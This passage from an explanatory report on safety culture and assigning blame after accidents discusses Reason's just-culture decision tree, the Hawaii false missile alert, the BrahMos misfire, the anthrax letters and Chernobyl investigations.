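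None of these studies is about catastrophes, because there are too few to analyze statistically. Researchers study injuries or small faults instead, but injuries may be a poor substitute. Injuries were the only one of Morrow's eleven measures unrelated to the overall score in both years. Before the 2005 explosion at their Texas City refinery, BP's managers mistakenly thought safety was improving because fewer workers were getting hurt, while the equipment and training that kept the refinery from exploding were deteriorating.

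Questionnaires can also miss the problem completely. *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) describes Stian Antonsen's research on an offshore platform where workers had filled in a safety survey before a serious accident. In the survey, they answered that people followed procedures and reported incidents, but interviews and a second survey after the accident showed that both happened much less than those answers suggested. The workers may have been hiding something, or they may have stopped noticing their own shortcuts, as Vaughan's theory would predict. Nearly everyone in Morrow's survey agreed that nuclear safety was their personal responsibility, and the researchers could learn almost nothing about a plant's performance from the answers to such questions.

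Surveys do sometimes give unfavorable results. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the regulator, used the regulator's own staff surveys to argue that too many of its employees were afraid to speak up. A bad result is probably more informative than a good one, since few people have a reason to invent it.

### Judging culture after an accident

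Barry Strauch worked for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, and he doubts that investigators should try to assess culture at all. After a disaster, employees are shocked and may be afraid of blame, so a questionnaire will measure the effects of the accident along with the culture that existed before it. Living among the staff gives a truer picture, but one researcher who did this at a grain company needed two years. Even if investigators could show that managers cared little about safety, they would still have to show that this caused the accident, because some organisations with indifferent managers operate safely when other defences work.

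Strauch describes a ship that hit a road bridge although its owner had exceeded the legal safety requirements and its audits had found only minor faults. Before the collision, an assessor would have rated the company well. Afterwards, investigators called it complacent and cited its good safety record as one of the reasons.

Strauch suggests that investigators look for decisions instead. They should identify specific things the organisation did or failed to do, and check that these came from several people acting in their official roles rather than from one person's quirks. They should then ask whether the accident would have happened otherwise, and whether the organisation acted against information it had or against what was obvious.

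His example is the Washington subway collision of 2009, in which a train under automatic control ran into a stationary one that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect. Nine people died. The transit authority had known for about five years that such circuits could fail, because two trains had nearly collided for a similar reason. It replaced components on this stretch of track two months before the accident. Six days before the accident, staff found the circuit unreliable, worked on it, and found it still unreliable. Nobody ordered the trains to slow down. This account explains the collision well without the word "culture", and it identifies a decision somebody could have made differently.

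The method works less well for habits that nobody decided on. No one at Minot ordered section heads to bring blank notebooks to meetings or told the squadron to ignore its printed schedule. An investigator who looked only for decisions could say that supervisors had failed to stop these habits, but might never learn how widespread they were.

### Does "culture" protect the people who set budgets?

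Strauch quotes an editorial in the journal *Safety Science* that called it "convenient" for investigators to sum up their findings as an inadequate safety culture. One reason to be suspicious of this conclusion is that everyone in an organisation shares its culture. Blaming the culture therefore blames both the technician who took a shortcut and the executive who cut the number of technicians, although only the executive had a choice about staffing.

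The official investigators of the Texas City refinery accident listed unrepaired equipment, maintenance that managers had put off, inadequate staffing, and training that had shrunk with its budget. Calling all this "weak safety culture" would be accurate in a way, but it would suggest that the refinery needed better attitudes when it also needed money.

After Malmstrom, the Air Force began a campaign to reinvigorate its "core values", with a day set aside for every airman to reflect on them. It also found $19 million for improvements that year, including repairs to launch centres, and James asked whether the service's spending had matched its stated priorities. The Defense Science Board had raised a similar concern in 2011, when it found that maintenance crews were still using a piece of essential test equipment more than 40 years old, which the Air Force did not plan to replace until 2017.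 Crews who heard that nuclear weapons were the first priority could compare that claim with the equipment they had.

Defenders of the concept can answer that using "culture" to protect managers is a misuse of it. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), in a paper for a nuclear waste conference, advise organisations that want a better safety culture to concentrate on how managers behave and what they decide. Managers can also lose their jobs over a finding about culture. *Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation* (2024) reports that after a B-1B bomber crashed in South Dakota in January 2024, investigators partly blamed "an unhealthy organizational culture", and the Air Force removed the colonel in charge of flying operations at the base. So the charge that "culture" protects managers is too broad. The local commanders at Malmstrom and in South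 Dakota, who controlled how their crews trained and how they treated mistakes, lost their posts, while the officials who decided how much money, equipment and experienced staff those bases received kept theirs.

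## When is an individual to blame?

Whether a technician deserves punishment for an unsafe act depends mostly on what she intended and what she knew, even if a shortage of staff explains why she was in a hurry. Very different acts can have the same result, so psychologists who study accidents sort unsafe acts by the thinking behind them.

### From slips to sabotage

Suppose again that a laboratory posts a tube of live anthrax labelled as dead. If the technician meant to write "live" but wrote "killed", she made a slip, meaning that her plan was right but she carried it out wrongly. If she wrote "killed" because she believed that a minute of gentle heat destroys spores, she made a mistake, meaning that she did what she intended but her plan was wrong.

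If she instead broke a rule on purpose but meant no harm, that is a violation. The violation is routine if everyone in the laboratory writes labels from memory and hardly notices any more. It is reckless if she knew the rule was a good one, had time to follow it, saw the danger and didn't bother. If she wanted live anthrax to reach somebody, it is sabotage.

A threat of dismissal can do very little about slips, because nobody decides to make one.

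### Reason's decision tree

In 1997 James Reason arranged these distinctions into a decision tree for managers deciding whether to discipline someone. SAFTENG's *Eliminating Latent Organizational Weaknesses*, which adapts the tree for industrial managers, advises them to work through it separately for each unsafe act, since one accident usually involves several.

Managers using the tree first consider whether the person intended both the act and the harm. If so, the case is sabotage and probably belongs with the courts. They then consider whether the person had taken alcohol or drugs and, if so, whether there was a medical reason. SAFTENG leaves this step out, but the *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, keeps it.

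The next step is to establish whether the person knowingly broke a rule. If so, managers also have to examine the rule. Under Traficom's chart, they check whether the instructions were available, functional, appropriate and understandable. A person who ignored good instructions may have been reckless, but if the instructions were unworkable and the person ignored them to get the job done, the fault is mostly in the organisation.

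If the person did not knowingly break a rule, managers apply the substitution test. They ask whether someone else, equally competent and well motivated, would have made the same error in the same circumstances. If a panel of peers thinks so, the person who made the error is probably blameless. If not, managers look for gaps in training, selection or experience, and consider negligence only if they find none.

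The last consideration is the person's history of errors. Earlier errors may be a good reason to retrain someone or suggest a different job, but they do not make the latest one more blameworthy, because some people are more absent-minded than others.

Other organisations have changed the steps. Network Rail's *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* has tests for deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. NHS Improvement's guide for English hospitals adds ill health and mitigating circumstances.

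The result of the substitution test depends on whom managers choose for comparison. A Minot airman who skipped the torch check might pass if they compared him with his own squadron and fail if they compared him with the crew at Barksdale. The worse a unit's habits are, the more the test excuses when managers compare its members only with one another. Reason limits this problem by asking first whether the person knowingly broke a rule, but a technician who copied the whole laboratory's bad habit could then count as reckless. SAFTENG makes an exception for rule-breaking that has become automatic, and recommends the substitution test for some violations too. That is fairer to the technician, provided that somebody then corrects the habit.

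The test also doesn't specify how many comparable people would have to make the error. Even if only one competent person in twenty would make it, somebody in a busy laboratory soon will. The jury also knows the outcome, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. SAFTENG estimates that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, but bases the figure only on "experience".

### Who draws the line?

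A just culture is a policy of punishing recklessness but not honest error. SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, reproduces a definition under which staff are not punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but are punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts.

Few people object to this in principle, but somebody has to decide which negligence is gross, and most of the people who could decide have a stake in the answer. A manager who attributes an error to bad training finds fault with whoever arranged the training, possibly himself. Peers may protect a friend. SAFTENG recommends that a small committee decide, rather than a single manager. A committee helps with individual bias, but not with interests that all its members share.

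An organisation's promise also doesn't bind a prosecutor. In January 2026 border officers at Detroit airport stopped Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe, two scientists from a National Institutes of Health (NIH) laboratory in Montana, who were carrying samples of mpox virus from the Republic of Congo. In June prosecutors charged them with conspiring to smuggle the virus and lying to border agents. FBI tests had confirmed that the virus was inactivated. In KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*, Daniel Jernigan, a former senior CDC official, said he remembered reprimands for missing documents of this kind but knew of no arrests. Lying to an officer, if they did it, is different from a paperwork error. But a scientist who finds an undocumented tube in her freezer now can't be sure whether she will be reprimanded or prosecuted.

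Sidney Dekker, in *A new Just Culture algorithm*, advises people to ask what is responsible for an accident before they ask who is. He argues that people's actions usually make sense given their tools and tasks, so an organisation can learn most by examining those. He is right about the order of the questions, although in some cases a person is still responsible. The chapter *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* gives the usual argument for treating some conduct as unacceptable, which is that if all conduct is tolerated, staff have little reason to report anything and managers lose credibility.

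### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency wrongly warned the public that a ballistic missile was about to hit the islands. The agency took 38 minutes to issue a correction, and later dismissed the officer who had sent the alert.

The governor first said that an employee had pushed the wrong button, which would have been a slip. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill around the change of shift. The supervisor played a recorded message that was identified as an exercise but also contained the words "this is not a drill". FCC investigators were at first unsure whether the officer had really been confused, according to Next TV's *FCC*. In their final report, quoted in Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false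 missile alert cites human error*, they concluded that he "believed that the missile threat was real", which makes his error a mistake rather than a slip.

This changes the remedy, because a confirmation prompt can catch someone who has clicked in the wrong place but will not stop someone who is sure that a missile is coming. The software had asked the officer to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, and he had confirmed it.

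On a strict reading, the Hawaii officer fails the substitution test. *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (Associated Press, 2018) reports that other workers understood that it was an exercise. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if a competent officer had a 30 per cent chance of misunderstanding the recording, four colleagues would all understand it about one time in four (0.7^4 = 0.24).

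His history counts more heavily against him. The agency reported that he had confused drills with real events before, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Considers Next Steps After False Hawaii WEA, EAS Alert*. That is a good reason to give him another job, but it was just as good before January 2018, when his managers left him in a post where he could alarm a whole state.

The FCC also found that the agency let one person send a missile alert without a colleague's approval, used software that did too little to separate test alerts from real ones, and had no plan for withdrawing a false alarm. The lack of a plan largely explains why the correction took 38 minutes. In a written statement, the FCC attributed the alert to "a combination of human error and inadequate safeguards". Hawaii's own investigators blamed weak management controls, poor software design and human factors, according to NPSTC's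 *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

A second person's approval would have been the most useful of these safeguards. Extra checks often fail because everyone shares the same false belief, but the officer's colleagues knew it was a drill, so almost any of them would have refused. The agency introduced such a rule after the alert. Its decision to remove the officer is defensible as a judgement that he was unsuited to the job, but much less so as a punishment for the panic, most of which happened because nobody had planned how to end it.

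### The BrahMos launch into Pakistan

Investigators in Hawaii published enough for outsiders to apply Reason's tree. The Indian Air Force disclosed much less after 9 March 2022, when it accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile came down about 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt no one, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*. Businessworld's *Commanding officer, others to blame for accidentally firing Brahmos missile into Pakistan* reports that the crew was taking part in an exercise that a higher command was inspecting.

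A military court of inquiry examined 16 witnesses, and in August the government dismissed a group captain, a wing commander and a squadron leader. In a statement quoted by Janes (2022), the air force said only that the three had deviated from standard operating procedures. More details emerged because the wing commander, Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court and the air force had to respond.

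In its reply, the air force said the missile's "combat connectors" had remained attached to a junction box, which led to the accidental firing. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force blamed the commander of the road convoy for not making sure that the connectors of all the loaded missiles were disconnected before the launcher moved. It said the launcher's commander then committed the "unsafe act" of launching the missile. It also blamed the combat crew, who knew the connectors were attached and did not stop him. Kazmi notes in an analysis for a Pakistani institute that the inquiry found violations of operating procedures issued in March 2021.

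Sharma, the engineering officer, replied that those procedures had "blatant gaps and ambiguities" about who should disconnect the missiles after a technical check, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). He said the decision belonged to the operations officer. He also said the commanding officer had briefed the team on a mission with one missile, then changed it to three and told the operations officer but not him. In his account, the air force chose engineers for their specialist training or experience with similar missiles, but had no such criteria for the operations officers who commanded launchers.

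If Sharma is right about the wording, his case falls under faulty procedures, and a comparable engineer might well have assumed that disconnection was someone else's job. If the procedures clearly gave him a duty to step in, his defence is much weaker. Each side has an interest in its version being believed, and the public, unlike the judges, can't check either account against the text of the procedures.

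The air force has also not disclosed why the launcher's commander fired. He may have pressed the wrong control, believed he was running a simulation, or known that the missile could launch and taken a chance. These would be a slip, a mistake and a reckless violation, and Reason's tree would lead to a different result for each.

A government lawyer told the court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He may well have been right, since India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. The risk of war is a strong reason to fix the system, but it isn't evidence of how careless Sharma was. If the commander had not fired, everyone who left the connectors attached would have behaved just as badly, and they would probably have kept their jobs.

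### Insiders who intend harm

A just culture doesn't protect people who want to cause harm, and better training or clearer labels won't stop them. An organisation has to keep such people out, limit what they can do alone, or notice them in time. The anthrax letters of 2001 show how hard this can be, even for an organisation that specialises in defence against biological weapons.

In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and sickened 17. When the Justice Department closed the case, it concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone (*Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, 2010). Ivins had died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury heard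 the case. Investigators had earlier spent years on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually cleared and paid to settle a lawsuit.

Scientists identified four genetic mutations in a few unusual colonies that grew from the spores in the letters. They then looked for the same mutations in more than 1,000 anthrax samples from Fort Detrick and other laboratories. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced each of them to a flask in Ivins's care. Investigators also relied on evidence about his conduct. He had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out, and they believed he had given them a misleading sample from the flask. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the department as saying that investigators had "conclusively determined" that the spores came from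 a batch he had created and maintained.

A committee of the National Academies reviewed the science and in February 2011 judged this too strong. The genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture. The committee thought the science alone could not establish the origin of the spores. It did not assess whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI and the Justice Department, whose response is listed among the department's *Amerithrax Documents*, answered that they had never relied on science alone. That is a fair reply, but it puts more weight on the circumstantial evidence. Other people had access to the flask, so even a perfect match would not identify the person responsible.

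The Army's failure to screen Ivins properly is easier to establish than his guilt. After his death, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his records and found a long history of disturbed behaviour that should have kept him from getting a security clearance. The Army could have learned of it from medical records he had allowed it to see. Someone with that history should not have worked alone with anthrax at night, whether or not he posted the letters.

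Stricter psychological screening would not necessarily find the next attacker. Nearly 9,000 people had approved access to the most dangerous pathogens in the United States in 2024. If one of them were dangerous, a test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would flag about 445 harmless people and, at best, the dangerous one. Staff might also avoid treatment for depression if they could lose their jobs over it. A two-person rule avoids both problems because it limits what anyone can do alone and doesn't require predicting who is dangerous. But it is expensive and does little to stop a scientist from taking a quantity too small for a colleague to notice.

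### The stand-down at Fort Detrick

In 2025 officials closed another laboratory at Fort Detrick, the NIH's Integrated Research Facility, which studies Ebola and other lethal viruses. They blamed both a person and the culture. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed that work had stopped at 5 pm on 29 April (Schemmel, 2025, *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations*).

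Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, blamed a contractor in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Jay Bhattacharya Halts NIH Lab Operations Over Biocontainment Breach* (2025). He said the contractor had fallen out with a colleague and damaged a protective suit on purpose. The incident happened in early March, he added, but he did not hear of it for weeks. On 14 May Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told senators that the FBI was investigating what looked like "a deliberate criminal act", according to a transcript in C-SPAN's *Health Human Services Sec. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Testifies on 2026* (2025).

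The stand-down, its date and the FBI's involvement are therefore well established. The evidence for the damage to the suit comes from statements by senior officials, not from a verdict. Other details are less certain. Members of Congress from Maryland wrote that Kennedy had testified to a contractor's possible exposure to Ebola, according to the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, McClain Delaney Lead Maryland Delegation Members in Demanding Answers* (2025), but this does not establish that the contractor was infected. The members took the account of a lovers' quarrel from press reports. In a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026), three of them were still asking what the FBI had found and whether the laboratory had changed any procedures. That month, local radio station WFMD described the facility as largely inactive.

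Officials also cited the laboratory's safety culture as a reason for the closure. Bhattacharya described a pattern of lax safety going back to the Biden administration. An HHS spokesman said the pause would last until the department could "correct the safety culture", according to *HHS Officially Suspends Research at NIH High-Security Pathogen Lab* (2025), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. The officials' account may be true, but they had a political reason to blame their predecessors, and the incident took place seven weeks after the new administration took office. Much of the public evidence for earlier incidents comes from unnamed sources.

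A poor culture could explain why news of a cut suit took weeks to reach the director, but it explains much less convincingly why someone would cut one. If the contractor cut the suit, removing that person deals with the immediate danger, and the delay needs a separate investigation. Staff may have hidden the incident, or reported it promptly to managers who did not pass it on.

### What punishment achieves

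People who favour individual accountability can argue that the prospect of punishment might well deter a reckless technician. They can also argue that the public has to trust laboratories it cannot inspect. After the arrests of Munster and Kwe, a county commissioner in Montana said of researchers who handle such viruses, "You can't pick and choose which rules you follow". Neighbours of a high-security laboratory have every reason to agree. Some people are also unsuited to dangerous work, and an organisation that can't remove them puts their colleagues at risk.

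The main drawback of punishment is that people hide their errors. Suppose an unreported error is discovered one time in ten. A self-interested technician will report it only if the penalty for hiding it is more than ten times the penalty for making it. If the penalty for an honest error is dismissal, no employer can threaten anything ten times worse. The practical solution is to make the penalty for honest error very small and the penalty for concealment severe.

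Danish air traffic control is the best-known real example. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that controllers could report their errors in confidence and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase, and so is a sudden rise in the number of errors. But the law also made it an offence not to report, and the reporting system was new, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from removing the punishment.

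Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found a similar pattern in hospitals in the 1990s. Contrary to her expectation, better-led nursing units had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because nurses there felt safer talking about mistakes. She compared only eight units, so this is suggestive at most. Neither example comes from a nuclear base or a high-security laboratory, where secrecy may discourage reporting even when managers don't punish it.

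Punishment can also take the place of repairs. Once an agency has dismissed somebody, it can tell the public that it has acted, and the pressure to pay for new software or more staff may ease. But an agency can do both, as Hawaii's did when it dismissed the officer and changed its rules.

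## How do investigations assign responsibility?

Federal and state officials both investigated the false missile alert in Hawaii. The Federal Communications Commission could criticise the alert software and recommend changes, but only the state, as the officer's employer, could dismiss him. Investigators' power to act on their findings affects who will talk to them, what they look for and when they stop looking.

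### Who investigates

The purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent future accidents. In many countries a permanent board does this work, and the international rules for aircraft accidents exclude assigning blame from its task. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), for example, cannot punish anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

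A command investigation, such as General Raaberg's into the Minot flight, serves the senior officer who ordered it. That officer may have to decide both what to change and whom to discipline. Prosecutors in a criminal inquiry have a narrower task, because they must show that a particular person broke a particular law.

| | Safety investigation | Command investigation | Criminal inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
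| Who appoints it | Usually a permanent board acts under its own legal powers | A commander or senior official | Police or prosecutors |
| What it protects | Often witness statements and cockpit recordings | Little beyond a suspect's right to silence | A suspect's right to silence |
| What it may conclude | Causes and recommendations | Facts, causes and who was accountable | Whether a named person committed a crime |
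| Who may face punishment | Nobody | People under the commander's authority | Anyone the court can try |

These purposes conflict when they depend on the same witness. A mechanic who admits he skipped a step may help prevent another crash, but he would be unwise to admit it to someone who reports to his commander. After a serious crash, the US Air Force therefore usually runs two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality. A second board, which does not see the confidential statements, gathers its own evidence for a public report, and that evidence may be used in lawsuits or disciplinary cases.

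### Where investigators stop

Suppose a laboratory sterilises its waste in a steam oven built into a wall. Staff load bags of live bacteria from the laboratory side, and after the heat has killed the bacteria, a porter unloads the bags through a second door in the corridor. An interlock keeps the corridor door locked until the oven has run. Each bag also has a strip of tape that turns black in the heat, and on every shift a second porter checks the tape.

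To save money, the manager cuts the night shift to one porter, reasoning that the interlock makes the second unnecessary. A week later the interlock starts to jam. A mechanic who hasn't heard about the cut switches the interlock off and orders a spare part, expecting the porters to check the tape. At two o'clock one morning, the porter opens the door, assumes the evening shift has run the oven, and puts a bag of live bacteria out with the ordinary rubbish.

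The immediate cause is that the porter did not look at the tape. He didn't look because that had always been the other porter's job. There was no other porter because the government had cut spending, the laboratory's grant had shrunk, and the manager had to save money. The causes can be traced further back, to the last election. All of these explanations are true, and the facts don't determine where an investigation should stop.

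According to *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described three points at which investigators usually stop: when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of failure that seems to explain the accident, or when they find something they can fix. A careless porter is a familiar kind of failure, and retraining him is an easy fix, so an investigator in a hurry could end the inquiry there.

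The mandate can also stop an investigation from looking for further causes. If the laboratory's own safety officer investigates, she can easily recommend a new instruction for porters, but she may hesitate to write that a safeguard was lost because her manager cut spending. Raaberg's mandate had a similar effect at Minot.

*What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2010) draws on interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators, many of whom stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which a practical remedy already existed. This is partly reasonable, because identifying a cause that nobody can change does little for prevention. But a remedy that is out of reach for an investigator may be within reach for a minister. If a hundred investigators each leave out short staffing because they can't fix it, readers of their reports won't learn that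 it contributed to a hundred accidents.

### One accident, three methods

An investigator's method also influences how they assign responsibility, and investigators often use the method already in place. Sweden's nuclear industry had been using the same method since the 1990s when *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) surveyed the alternatives for the country's nuclear regulator.

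In a barrier analysis, the investigator identifies the hazard and the people it could hurt, lists everything that should have kept them apart, and establishes what happened to each barrier. In the oven case, the hazard is the bacteria and the people at risk are the refuse collectors. The interlock was off. The tape worked, but nobody read it because the second porter, who should have, no longer worked at night. The obvious recommendations are to repair the interlock and restore the check. The method is quick and concrete, and these recommendations would probably prevent a repeat for a while, but the analysis doesn't explain why two barriers were lost within a week of each other.

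The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) goes further back. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, built a list of possible holes in James Reason's Swiss cheese, starting from more than 300 naval aviation accidents, and arranged it in four levels:

| Level | The oven accident |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The porter did not look at the tape |
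| Preconditions for unsafe acts | He was tired and alone |
| Unsafe supervision | Nobody followed up the disabled interlock |
| Organisational influences | The manager cut the night shift |

An investigator using HFACS would conclude that people failed at every level. The system's fixed list of failures lets researchers add up the results of hundreds of accidents, but it also counts the manager's decision as a failure, even though that decision was reasonable while the interlock worked.

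Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen without anything failing, and she based her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on that idea. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for applying the model to a past accident. The investigator draws the control structure, which consists of the people and devices that are supposed to keep the process safe, the instructions passed down between them and the information that comes back. For each person, the investigator then establishes what they were responsible for, what they believed at the time and why their decision made sense to them.

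In the oven case, the manager believed that the interlock was on and the mechanic believed that there were two porters. Both beliefs had been true until shortly before the accident. The flaw was that nobody was required to tell the person who set the staffing when a safeguard was out of use. A CAST investigator would probably recommend that anyone who disables a safeguard inform that person, and that permission to run without it expire after a few days. This explanation is the best of the three, but it takes the most work, because the investigator has to interview managers and perhaps regulators as well as the porter. It is also of little help to a commander who must decide within days whether to discipline anyone.

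An article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, argues that methods based on cause and effect no longer suit modern process plants. That seems too sweeping, since a barrier analysis would find most of what went wrong with the oven. But the article is right that people rarely notice the accident model behind their method. Erik Hollnagel, who helped interview the Swedish investigators, calls the result "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". People don't reliably correct a bad model after an accident either. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that people can often explain a major accident in a way that fits what they already believed.

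### Chernobyl in 1986

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine tested whether reactor 4's turbine could keep supplying electricity as it slowed down, until the emergency generators started. Electrical engineers had planned the test and assumed that it would not affect the reactor's safety. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat. The power fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators could raise it only to 200, by pulling almost all the control rods out of the core. They ran the test anyway. An operator then pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the power surged until the reactor exploded.

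Four months after the Chernobyl accident, Soviet scientists explained it to more than 500 experts in Vienna. The following week, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The report attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" and said that features of the reactor had made their effects much worse. Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe* quoted the chairman of the Soviet atomic energy committee, who more bluntly blamed "gross violations of operating regulations by the workers".

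The group knew that at low power any increase in the reactor's power tended to cause a further increase, and it thought that the designers had relied too heavily on the operators. It also warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be correct in every detail. But its evidence came almost entirely from the Soviet delegation, and the group later acknowledged that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop others.

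### What changed by 1992

The Soviet delegation had left out a defect in the shutdown system. Water in this type of reactor absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. When the water boils into steam, fewer neutrons are lost and the power rises, which boils more water. The control rods absorb neutrons and slow the reaction down. Below its absorbing part, each rod had a length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When the rod was raised, the graphite kept water out of the space it left. The graphite of a fully raised rod sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began to move down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up at first. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

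Some foreign analysts suspected this defect before Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. In late 1986 the analysts tried to reproduce the surge from the data released in Vienna, found that the steam effect alone was too weak, and looked for something else that could have added power. After the Soviet acknowledgement, it emerged that staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the defect in 1983. The chief designer had told the other plants and said he would correct it, but had not done so.

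Two Soviet committees reinvestigated the Chernobyl accident, and the IAEA's advisory group used their reports to revise its own. The revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), withdrew or qualified many of the accusations against the operators.

| What the operators did, according to the 1986 report | What the group concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Let the power fall to 30 megawatts by mishandling the controls | The cause is unknown and may not have been an error |
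| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, although there should have been one |
| Ran too many cooling pumps | No document forbade using all eight, but the flow through some was too high |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and a shutdown then might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | One of two levels of protection stayed on, and this did not affect the accident |
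| Left too few control rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than the operators knew |

The last accusation shows that investigators can correctly identify a violation but at first misjudge what it means. In 1986 the group wrote that a computer printout had given the operator a clear warning just before the test. By 1992 it thought he probably had not known how many rods remained in effect. The equipment that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the controls, took 10 to 15 minutes, and had become unreliable during the test. The operators also thought the minimum number of rods was meant to keep the power even across the core, and did not know that the steam effect grew stronger with fewer rods inserted.

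The group still criticised the operators severely. They had left the emergency cooling system off for about 11 hours at half power, which the test did not require. When they couldn't reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. They had also raised the rods so far that a rapid shutdown would have been difficult even with well-designed rods. The group called the changes to the test most reprehensible, and also called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the rod defect for so long without correcting it.

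INSAG-7, the 1992 report on the Chernobyl accident, does not establish for certain what started the power surge. It adds that this does not really matter, because the control rods could have caused the surge and needed correcting either way. That is the right approach to preventing accidents, but a court trying the designer would need to know whether the defect he left in place had actually destroyed the reactor.

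The group's broadest conclusion was that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture" among the people who designed, ran and regulated Soviet reactors. Like many cultural explanations, this applies to everyone from the minister to the night shift, and the facts behind it are more useful. A 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad had shown similar weaknesses, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know its cause.

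### The trial and the missing records

In 1987 a Soviet court convicted six men who had worked at the Chernobyl plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *6 Guilty in Chernobyl Blast, Sentenced to Labor Camps*. None of the reactor's designers was among them. The former director, the former chief engineer and his assistant, Anatoly Dyatlov, received the maximum sentence of ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp* reported that the court heard 51 witnesses, 13 of whom had radiation sickness, and that the three men accepted professional responsibility but denied criminal liability.

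The criminal case later helped to discredit the official account. Nikolai Steinberg, who led one of the two Soviet committees, told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and its scientific supervisor, the Kurchatov Institute, refused to give him the operators' logs and the recordings from the reactor's instruments. A senior judge then let his team read the prosecution's evidence, which was kept in a separate room at the Supreme Court because it was radioactive. Steinberg also says that the Kurchatov Institute examined 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and accepted only one, in which the descending rods and the steam effect combined to cause the surge. The institute then prepared the report for Vienna.

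Steinberg was not a neutral witness, since he had been chief engineer at Chernobyl and represented a regulator whose predecessors had approved the reactor. But the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute signed the other committee's report, which he says did not differ in principle from his. Their signatures support his conclusions, because people seldom sign a document that blames their own work unless the evidence is strong.

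In a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov argued that the 1992 report had repeated a mistake he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987, about the temperature of the cooling water. He had an interest in clearing his name, but the group that wrote the report had itself warned that further information might change the account of the accident again.

### Judging when the outcome is known

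Everyone who judged the Chernobyl operators knew that the reactor had exploded. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgement. Students in Israel read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those whose account included a sentence saying that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Those told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among students who were not told the result.

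In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They overestimated how much they would have foreseen, an effect called hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2021 with nearly 900 participants and found the same effect.

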